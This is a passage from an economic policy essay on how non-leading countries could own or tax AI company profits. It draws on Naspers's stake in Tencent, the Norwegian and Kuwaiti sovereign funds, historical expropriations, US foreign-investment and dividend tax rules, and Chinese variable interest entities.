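A share that pays 2% of its price in dividends returns 6% a year if those dividends grow by 4% a year, while one that pays 5% returns 7% even if its dividends grow by only 2%. Too high a starting price can reduce returns even when growth is fast, as happened in China. Between 2000 and 2019, China's GDP per head grew by 8.4% a year and its companies' earnings per share by 7.9%, but local investors earned only 5.5% a year after inflation. In Brazil, where GDP per head grew by 1.1% a year, shares returned 9.9% a year over a slightly longer period. Anthropic's shareholders could easily be disappointed in the same way as China's, because at the end of its first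 day on the stock exchange the company was worth about 27 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

Competition passes many of the gains to customers and workers. Ritter notes that airlines and carmakers grew greatly without making their owners rich, while cigarette companies earned their shareholders high returns in a shrinking industry. He concludes that new technology doesn't raise profits unless companies have lasting monopolies. This is consistent with Nordhaus's low estimate of the share of gains that innovators keep.

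Transformative AI could weaken this pattern, which comes from a period when workers received most of national income. If AI raised the capital share from 40% to 90%, profits would grow much faster than GDP, and even a competitive industry would have to pay whoever financed its machines. But new shares and high starting prices would still reduce investors' returns. An investor who wanted a constant fraction of the growing profits would have to keep buying new shares as companies issued them.

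### Cheap cables and their bankrupt owners

During the internet boom of the late 1990s, telecommunications companies spent billions of dollars laying undersea cables. Global Crossing, founded in 1997, was worth more than $40 billion at its peak. Its rivals laid cables along the same routes, and improved equipment let each fibre carry far more data. Capacity grew much faster than demand, and the price of sending data across the Atlantic fell by around 90% in a few years. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002. By October of that year, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had fallen 78% from its peak, and it didn't return to that level until 2015.

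The cables still worked, so call centres and software firms in India could use them to serve American customers cheaply, and internet companies built video services that would have cost far too much at the old prices. Indian savers had invested very little in the boom, but India gained from it as a user of the cables.

Foreign buyers later bought the cables at very low prices. A Singaporean state-owned company paid $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganised Global Crossing in 2003. The Indian company VSNL, part of the Tata group, paid the American company Tyco $130 million for a worldwide cable network that Tyco had spent more than $2 billion building.

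Companies could also build too many AI data centres to earn a good return on them, and customers in India or Peru would then get cheap computing again. But a buyer who waited for the crash might get less for the money than a buyer of undersea cables did, because a cable can last 25 years and an AI chip may be out of date in five. The building and its power supply would keep their value for longer, but a buyer couldn't move them to India.

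Railways may be another case in which late buyers did better. Ritter wrote in 2005 that the owners of American railways had done badly. Dimson, Marsh and Staunton find in the *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* that railway shares have beaten the US market since 1900, even though railways have shrunk from 63% of that market to under 1%. Their data cover two more decades, in which railways did well, but the starting date probably matters too. Companies that owned about a quarter of American track went bankrupt in the 1890s, including the Santa Fe in 1893, so someone who bought in 1900 avoided those losses.

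### South Africa's stake in Tencent

Some foreign owners who bought early became extremely rich. According to its *Annual Report*, the South African media company Naspers acquired 46.5% of Tencent, which ran the Chinese messaging service QQ, in May 2001. It paid $32 million while Tencent was losing money, according to the South China Morning Post. The deal valued all of Tencent at about $69 million.

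By March 2018, Naspers' stake in Tencent was worth $175 billion, according to CNN's *This South African company bet on Tencent in 2001* (2018). That was nearly 5,500 times what Naspers paid, a gain of about 67% a year for almost 17 years. Its share of Tencent had fallen to 33% by then, mainly because Tencent had issued new shares. Naspers raised nearly $10 billion by selling 2% of Tencent and has sold more since. A fall in Tencent's share price can still hurt South African savers. Ncube (2026), in *Naspers and Prosus Shares Fall 34% This Year*, blames the decline in Naspers' shares on the falling value of its Tencent stake.

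The biggest South African beneficiary was the pension fund for government employees. In June 2019, it owned about 16% of Naspers, a stake worth R245 billion, according to TechCentral (2019). That was roughly R4,200, or almost $300, for every person in South Africa. The gain made the fund better able to pay its members' pensions and less likely to need a rescue by taxpayers. Members didn't receive the money directly, because their pensions depend on salary and years of service.

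Other South Africans benefited if they had savings in the stock market. Naspers made up almost 25% of one Johannesburg share index in 2019 (Daily Maverick, 2019), so most private pension funds owned a lot of it. More than a quarter of the workforce was unemployed, and people without a pension or other savings got little or nothing. Foreigners also received part of the gain. Vanguard, BlackRock and Norway's sovereign fund are among the largest holders listed in *Naspers Ltd (NPNJn)*.

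Naspers' stake in Tencent helped South Africa own more abroad than it owed. Codera's *Composition of SA Inc's foreign asset position* notes that the country's net international investment position has been positive since 2015 despite a persistent current account deficit, and attributes this partly to Naspers' investments. Much less of the gain appeared in gross national income (GNI). Kantor (2019), in *Foreign assets held by South Africans now as valuable as foreign liabilities*, calculated that South Africa's foreign assets were paying only about 1% a year. Tencent's wages and most of the taxes on its profits stayed in China.

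Indirect ownership also had a disadvantage, because for years the stock market valued Naspers at less than its Tencent shares alone. This was partly because investors doubted how well Naspers would use the money, and they couldn't easily change its management. In 2004, about 712,000 unlisted shares with 1,000 votes each could outvote nearly 297 million ordinary shares. Savers who own part of OpenAI through SoftBank could similarly see their shares rise less than OpenAI's value.

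The pension fund also came to depend heavily on Naspers, which made up almost 21% of its listed shares in 2019, according to BusinessTech. The fund's manager wanted it to sell some of its Naspers shares, and a trade union worried that Naspers relied on the goodwill of the Chinese government.

Naspers shows that an investor in an outside country can own a large part of a leading country's most successful technology company. Repeating this with today's AI leaders would be very hard, because $32 million would buy about 0.002% of Anthropic at its offer price. An outside country would have to find the next Tencent while it was still small and pay for many failures along the way, as Naspers did. In the year to March 2002, Naspers's internet businesses made an operating loss of R705 million, more than two and a half times the R274 million it paid for Tencent, according to BusinessLive's *Naspers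 CEO Bob van Dijk’s uphill battle* (2021). A government making the same bets with public money might have lost patience before one succeeded.

### How Kuwait and Norway exchanged oil for shares

Kuwait and Norway relied on large incomes rather than lucky investments. Kuwait set up a board in London to invest its surplus oil revenue in 1953, eight years before independence. In 1976 it created a fund for future generations with half of the state's reserves and required the government to add 10% of its revenue every year. By the late 1980s, Kuwait was earning more from its foreign investments than from oil in some years.

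Kuwait's fund served as insurance when Iraq invaded in 1990. The country's oil income stopped, but Iraq couldn't reach its assets abroad. The government in exile spent tens of billions of dollars from them on supporting its citizens, paying its allies and rebuilding the country. A country would want similar protection from AI shares if AI destroyed its export business. The comparison is imperfect because the invasion had little effect on the value of Kuwait's foreign shares, whereas competition could leave AI shares paying little just when a country needed the money.

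Norway passed the law for its oil fund in 1990, made the first deposit in 1996 and began buying shares in 1998. The money comes from a 78% tax on oil companies' profits and from the state's own holdings in oil fields. The fund invests only abroad, partly so that oil money doesn't push up Norwegian wages and prices and make other exports uncompetitive. Since 2017, the government has aimed to spend no more than about 3% of the fund each year, which is the government's estimate of the fund's long-run return after inflation. At the fund's current size, 3% is about $11,000 per Norwegian. Investment gains now account for more than half of the fund's value.

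Neither country had to give up much consumption to buy its first shares. Oil under the seabed was already an asset, and selling it to buy shares exchanged one form of wealth for another. Norway could also tax oil companies very heavily because the oil can't move. An outside country has no similar power to tax an American AI company, and AI may reduce that country's income just when it needs money to invest.

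### Saving without oil

Other countries could copy Norway's method more easily than its income. Its fund buys small stakes in thousands of companies, costs about 4 cents a year for every $100 it manages, and follows a spending rule that ministers would be embarrassed to break. Any country could run a small fund this way, although it would have to accept owning many companies that do badly.

The money could come from several places:

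- **Minerals.** Botswana has saved some of its diamond revenue in a foreign fund since the 1990s. The Democratic Republic of Congo could do the same with tantalum, which can't move abroad to avoid tax any more than oil can. In a very poor country, though, clinics and roads may be a better use of the money.
- **Taxes on foreign companies.** Ireland collects so much corporate tax from American technology and drug companies that it now puts 0.8% of GDP a year into a fund for future costs. Few countries host enough foreign profit to do this.
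- **Compulsory pensions.** Chile requires employees to save 10% of their pay, and its pension funds invest a large part of the money abroad. These savings belong to individuals, who may demand them back early. During the pandemic, Chileans withdrew about $50 billion.
- **Central bank reserves.** Switzerland's central bank keeps roughly a quarter of its foreign reserves in shares. A country with small reserves can't take that risk, because it may need them in the same crisis that makes share prices fall.

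A fund built from ordinary savings grows slowly. Suppose a country puts 0.5% of GDP a year into foreign shares that return 5% after inflation, while its economy grows by 4%. The fund would be worth about 2.6% of GDP after five years and about 11% after 20. If an AI boom then made the shares five times as valuable, the five-year fund would be worth 13% of GDP and the 20-year fund 55%. Spending 3% of the fund each year would provide 0.4% or 1.7% of GDP, respectively. A country that expects transformative AI within five years therefore can't build a large stake in time unless it already has pension funds or reserves it can move into shares.

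Borrowing would be faster, but most outside countries pay too much interest for this to work. Kenya borrowed $1.5 billion in February 2024 at a yield of more than 10%. Dimson and colleagues put the average return on American shares since 1900 at 9.8% a year, before adjusting for inflation. If Kenya had used the loan to buy shares that earned this average, it would have lost a little money each year, and it would still have owed the full $1.5 billion after a crash.

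## How secure a foreign claim on AI profits would be

A country that saves for 20 years to build a stake in foreign AI companies relies on another country's government, courts and company directors throughout that time, and afterwards for as long as it hopes to be paid. Suppose a foreign fund owns 5% of an AI company worth 1,000, so its stake is worth 50. The fund could lose some or all of that in several ways.

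| What happens | What the fund has left |
|---|---|
| **Seizure:** the government takes the shares without paying | Nothing |
| **Freezing:** the government blocks sales and dividends | 50 on paper, and no cash until the freeze ends |
| **Dilution:** the company gives a public fund as many new shares as already exist | 25 |
| **Special tax:** the government takes half of all dividends paid to foreigners | 50 if it can sell to a local buyer, but half the income if it can't |
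| **Forced sale:** the fund has to sell within months, to buyers who know it | Perhaps 35 in cash, and no part of later gains |
| **Exclusion:** the company doubles its shares by selling new ones to insiders at half price | 37.5 |
| **Retention:** the company never pays a dividend | 50 on paper, for as long as someone will buy the shares |

In the exclusion row, the company raises 500 and is then worth 1,500, but the fund's stake falls from 5% to 2.5%. If the insiders had paid the full price, the fund would still have a stake worth 50, though with a smaller percentage of the company's later earnings than before.

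AI companies already normally retain their profits instead of paying dividends. SpaceX, which owns xAI, expects to pay no cash dividends in the foreseeable future, according to Business Today (2026), and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the same of Anthropic. Outside shareholders can't insist on dividends. At SpaceX, for example, Elon Musk was to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the company's listing, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But American shareholders are in the same position, and foreigners can sell their shares just as easily. The other ways of losing a claim mostly depend on governments.

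### Russia in 1918, Mexico in 1938 and Russia again in 2022

Before the First World War, more than a million French savers lent money to the Russian state, encouraged by their own government. French investments in Russia came to about 12 billion gold francs. In February 1918 the new Bolshevik government cancelled all the old regime's foreign debts. France and Britain were great powers and had troops in Russia for part of the civil war that followed, but they couldn't force the Bolsheviks to repay.

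British holders of tsarist bonds got some money in 1986, largely from tsarist deposits held in London since the revolution. French holders had to wait until November 1996, when Russia agreed to pay $400 million, about 1% of the original investment when valued in gold. That same month, Russia sold its first international bond since the revolution. Even powerful claimants recovered something only when they held the debtor's assets or the debtor wanted to borrow again.

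Mexico paid much sooner. In March 1938 President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated the foreign oil companies after they defied a court ruling on wages. The companies organised a boycott of Mexican oil, and the US government accepted Mexico's right to take the property but insisted on compensation. American companies received about $29 million under a 1942 settlement. The British-controlled Mexican Eagle, which had produced most of the oil, settled in 1947 for about $130 million including interest, paid over 15 years.

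The companies had demanded far more, partly for oil still in the ground. But the economist Noel Maurer argued in *The Empire Struck Back* (2011) that Mexico paid them more than their property had been worth. Mexico also had much to gain by settling. Along with the 1941 agreement to value the American property, the United States offered it about $70 million in loans and currency support, more than twice what Mexico would pay the American companies. An outside country with shares in an American AI company would be the claimant, but it would have no comparable loans or trade to offer.

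Even a powerful state can lose access to its foreign assets within days. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. Most of the reserves frozen in Europe are held at Euroclear in Belgium. Russia still legally owns them but can't use them, and the EU has taken most of the profit that Euroclear earns by reinvesting the cash. Sanctions also blocked foreign shares belonging to millions of ordinary Russians, because the shares were held through a Russian depository that kept them at Euroclear and similar companies.

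European governments have been much slower to take the money itself. In December 2025 they chose to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine on their own credit, after Belgium objected that it could be liable if a loan backed by the Russian assets went wrong. Four EU countries pushed again to use the assets in August 2026, according to Euronews' *Four EU countries renew push to use Russian assets to support Ukraine* (2026). In September, The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026) relayed a report that the European Commission was considering a separate entity to hold them. The Commission was unwilling to reopen the debate without a guarantee of success, according to Euronews' *Russian assets not the focus now, Brussels says as calls grow louder* (2026).

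Afghanistan, a weaker claimant, had less protection than Russia. When the Taliban took power in 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves. It later moved half to a fund in Switzerland meant to benefit Afghans, and kept the rest in New York while relatives of people killed in the September 11 attacks sued for it. Afghanistan had no American assets worth seizing in return, whereas Russia was able to trap Western companies' money.

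Both freezes followed a war or a violent change of government, so they are weak evidence of the risk to Norway or Kenya in ordinary times. But a country can't be sure it will stay on good terms with the United States for 20 years, and a freeze takes effect before the owner can sell.

### American rules for foreign owners

Foreigners can buy most listed American shares without asking permission. SpaceX set out to sell shares to them in its initial offering. Its *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), which followed EU rules, offered small investors up to 55,555,555 shares, a tenth of the total SpaceX planned to sell.

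Larger or more active investors may face review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that checks foreign investments for national security risks. CFIUS can examine any purchase that gives a foreigner control of an American business. Since 2018 it has also been able to examine small stakes in companies with sensitive technology, if the investor gets a board seat, a say in important decisions or access to technical secrets. The committee can impose conditions, and the president can block a deal or undo a completed one. Norway's 1.3% stake in Nvidia does not call for such a review, but a fund that wanted influence over a private AI company could face one.

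US rules on foreign investment increasingly depend on who else the investor does business with. A February 2025 policy promised closer scrutiny of Chinese investors and easier entry for allies that "avoid partnering with United States foreign adversaries", according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). CFIUS has been testing a scheme in which frequent investors supply information in advance so that later reviews go faster. The proposed conditions include limited ties to adversary countries in ownership, staff and supply chains, according to Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program*. A fund from a country that works closely with China could struggle to qualify.

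The United States can also force a sale. A 2024 law required the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or see the app banned. The deal closed in January 2026 and left ByteDance with just under 20% of a new company that the White House had valued at about $14 billion, well below many analysts' estimates. One of the buyers was MGX, from Abu Dhabi, which shows that the United States objected to Chinese control rather than to foreign ownership in general.

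The United States taxes dividends at very different rates depending on the foreign owner's country. It normally takes 30% of dividends paid to foreigners. Tax treaties often cut this to 15%, and some exempt pension funds. Kenya has no such treaty, so if an American company pays $100 in dividends to a Kenyan pension fund, the fund gets $70, while a Canadian pension fund gets the full $100. Foreigners generally owe no American tax when they sell shares at a profit, so a Kenyan saver loses little from the lack of a treaty as long as AI companies pay no dividends.

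Foreign governments get better terms. Under section 892 of the US tax code, they and many sovereign wealth funds pay no US tax on dividends from companies they don't control, whether or not their country has a tax treaty with the US. If Kenya's planned sovereign fund owned the shares instead of a pension fund, it could receive the whole $100.

The exemption ends if the foreign government owns half of a business or has "effective control" of it. In December 2025 the US Treasury proposed a broad test of control based on loans, business dealings and contractual rights as well as votes (HSF Kramer, 2026). This could matter to Abu Dhabi, which has invested in OpenAI and is its partner in a data centre. After investors objected, the Treasury proposed in June 2026 to leave existing holdings under the old rules unless a fund increases its stake enough to gain control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent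 promised "a stable environment" for sovereign funds, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Treasury, IRS Provide Section 892 Tax Relief for Sovereign Investors* (2026). The Treasury has not yet issued the final rule.

### The tax that Congress nearly passed

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a much bigger change, Section 899 of its budget bill, which would have raised taxes on investors from countries whose taxes Congress considered unfair to American companies. The increase would have applied to individuals, businesses and governments, according to Cooley's *Treasury Department Asks Congress to Drop Proposed Legislation to Increase Tax Rates* (2025). The targets included several European countries, Canada and Australia, according to Bloomberg Government's *Treasury Deal Kills ‘Revenge Tax’ That Spooked Wall Street*.

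The rate would have risen by 5 percentage points a year, so a saver who paid 15% on dividends under a treaty would have paid 20% in the first year and 35% in the fourth. Canadians own at least $1 trillion of American shares and receive roughly $10 billion a year in dividends from them. If the increase had applied to all of those dividends, they would have paid an extra $500 million in tax in the first year and $2 billion in the fourth. Canada's digital services tax, one of the taxes Congress objected to, was expected to raise only about $1 billion a year.

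Congress dropped Section 899 within weeks. On June 26, 2025, Bessent announced that the other G7 countries had agreed to exempt American companies from the Pillar Two minimum taxes, according to Linklaters' *Section 899 Targeting “Unfair Foreign Taxes” To Be Removed*. Wall Street had also feared that the tax would drive away foreign money. Tax experts quoted by Investment Officer thought similar retaliation was still a risk.

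The episode is partly reassuring for a foreign shareholder, because the need for foreign money helped to stop the tax. The worry is that the threat worked, since countries gave up revenue to end it. Kenya took no part in the negotiations, and its tax on foreign digital sellers is the sort of measure that section 899 was meant to punish.

### Owning a Chinese company through contracts

Investors in many Chinese technology companies have a weaker claim to begin with. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of internet businesses, so companies such as Tencent and Alibaba use a structure called a *variable interest entity*:

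1. Foreigners buy shares in a holding company, usually registered in the Cayman Islands.
2. The holding company owns a subsidiary in China that is allowed to have foreign owners.
3. Chinese citizens, often the founders, own a separate company that holds the restricted licences.
4. Contracts give the subsidiary control of the licensed company and a right to its profits, usually as fees for services.

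South African savers who own part of Tencent through Naspers therefore have a stake in a Cayman company, not in the company that holds Tencent's Chinese internet licences. The Cayman company's rights to part of the business depend on contracts and on Chinese courts' willingness to enforce them. By contrast, foreigners who buy Z.ai's shares in Hong Kong own part of the Chinese company itself.

Contracts did not protect Alibaba's foreign owners from losing its payment service, Alipay. Yahoo, which owned about 43% of Alibaba, disclosed in 2011 that Alipay had moved to a company controlled by Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and said it hadn't approved the transfer. Ma said Chinese licensing rules required domestic ownership. The two sides settled within months, and Alibaba later received a third of Alipay's parent company, so foreign shareholders recovered part of what they had lost.

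The Chinese government can do more damage to foreign investors than a founder can. In July 2021 it banned companies that tutor children in school subjects from making a profit, and barred foreigners from owning them through such contracts. Shares in TAL and New Oriental, two of the largest, lost more than half their value in a day. Beijing hasn't treated technology companies this way. Rules from 2023 let companies that use these contracts list abroad if they register with the regulator. This gave the contracts some official recognition but didn't make them easier to enforce.

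American policy is also limiting who can invest. The US Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations*, proposed in October 2026 and open for comment until December 7, would prohibit Americans from making some technology investments in foreign companies and require them to report others. According to Stan's *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals* (2026), the targets are AI, chips and biotechnology in China and Russia. Investors elsewhere could replace some of the American money, but if fewer Americans own Chinese AI companies, the Chinese government has less reason to fear a reaction from the US government when it changes the rules for foreigners.

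### Why a leading country would keep paying

The most practical reason to pay foreign investors is to attract more of their money. Foreigners own perhaps $7 trillion of the big American technology companies. At a dividend yield of 1%, they receive about $70 billion a year, which the United States would save by stopping the payments. But foreigners have recently been buying about $1.2 trillion of new American shares and bonds a year, or 4% of US GDP. Losing even a tenth of that, $120 billion a year, would cost the country more than it saved.

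AI companies need some of this money themselves. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing and had committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute. Growing revenue may cover the difference, but frightening investors now would make any shortfall harder to fund.

The United States could lose one reason to honor foreign claims if it came to finance all its new investment itself, as the leading economies do in Latham-Proença's central scenario. If the foreign holdings then became ten times as valuable and paid 5% a year, foreigners would receive $3.5 trillion annually and Americans would get nothing in return. Seizing the shares would raise American GNI by $3.5 trillion a year without changing American GDP. In Benzell and colleagues' model, by contrast, the United States draws in the world's capital for decades. Foreign claims would then be safest while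 foreigners were still financing the boom and least safe once it began to produce profits.

The threat of retaliation is a second deterrent, because Americans own about $40 trillion of assets abroad that foreign governments could seize in return. If foreigners' American shares became ten times as valuable and nothing else changed, American assets abroad would fall from 58% of foreign claims on the United States to 15%. Most of these assets are in rich countries, so a threat by Kenya to seize American property would do little to deter the United States. But the Netherlands could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, and Taiwan could threaten to withhold chips, for as long as the United States couldn't make its own.

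Bostrom suggests adding to this leverage by giving several countries cryptographic keys. American data centres would stop working unless enough of these countries, say a third, kept sending approval. This wouldn't depend on the US needing money. But the US government would have to allow such switches, and a government planning a seizure would presumably remove them first.

Treaties and courts offer some protection whatever the state of the economy. The United States has investment treaties with about 40 countries that require compensation for expropriation, though not with Kenya, India or Norway. The US Constitution also requires compensation. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court held that the government owed it to a Russian company whose shipbuilding contracts it had taken over during the First World War, even though Washington didn't recognise the Soviet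 government. Citizens of an enemy country in wartime have no such protection. In 1918, the United States seized and auctioned the American business of the German drug company Bayer.

These protections are strongest against outright seizure, the least likely danger for a friendly country. They do much less to prevent taxes and asset freezes. Investment treaties mostly exclude taxation, and Congress can override a tax treaty by passing a later law, as section 899 would have done.

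A reputation for fairness matters mainly to a state that wants something from others, and a self-sufficient country leading in AI would want less. But it would still need to reassure its own citizens. Americans own more than four-fifths of American shares. A share of Nvidia carries the same rights whether its owner lives in Norway or the United States, and a company can't easily stop paying foreign shareholders while still paying American ones. If the government took foreigners' shares, American owners might worry about losing theirs too.

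Foreign shareholders' most durable protection is probably that Americans own the same shares, but this only deters measures that American owners would notice or fear. They would have little objection to a higher tax on dividends sent abroad, especially if it paid for lower taxes at home. Small foreign holders may benefit from being treated the same as large ones. India's few billion dollars in American shares are too small a holding to be worth seizing, and a general tax on foreigners would also anger Japan and Canada. If those countries negotiated exemptions for themselves, India would lose their protection.

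### A share abroad or a tax at home

A government that taxes AI services where people use them doesn't need to trust a foreign court. In the earlier example, a company with $200 million of sales in Kenya owes the Kenyan government $6 million a year. At a dividend of 1%, Kenya's government would need $600 million of American shares to receive the same cash, and Kenyan pension funds, which lose 30% to withholding, would need $857 million. If the shares returned 5% a year including price gains, the government would need $120 million of them, but it would have to sell some each year.

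The shares and the tax would also respond differently to the same events:

| What happens | Kenya's American AI shares | Kenya's tax on AI sales |
|---|---|---|
| The United States freezes Kenyan assets | No cash until the freeze ends | Continues if companies keep selling |
| AI companies keep their profits | No dividends | No effect |
| Competition removes most AI profit | Pay little | Continues, though Kenyans bear most of it |
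| Kenyans switch to free models on local computers | Little effect | Raises less |
| AI companies withdraw from Kenya | Little effect | Raises nothing |
| AI replaces Kenya's exports | May pay more | Raises less, because Kenyans have less to spend |

The tax raises money only while trade continues, and Kenya bears most of the risk that it stops. Losing $200 million in sales would barely affect a company with worldwide sales of $100 billion, so Kenya has little leverage over it. But the company would rather pay 3% than give up a profitable market, even if the American economy no longer needed anything from Kenya. The greater danger is that Washington could threaten tariffs, as it has over other digital taxes.

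The last row of the table is the strongest argument for owning shares as well as taxing AI purchases. If AI left most Kenyans without paid work, they couldn't buy much AI, and a tax on their purchases would raise almost nothing. Shares could still pay dividends if the United States allowed it. Having both the tax and the shares would protect Kenya against more kinds of economic trouble than either alone, but not against a dispute with the United States, which could respond to the tax by taking more of the dividends.
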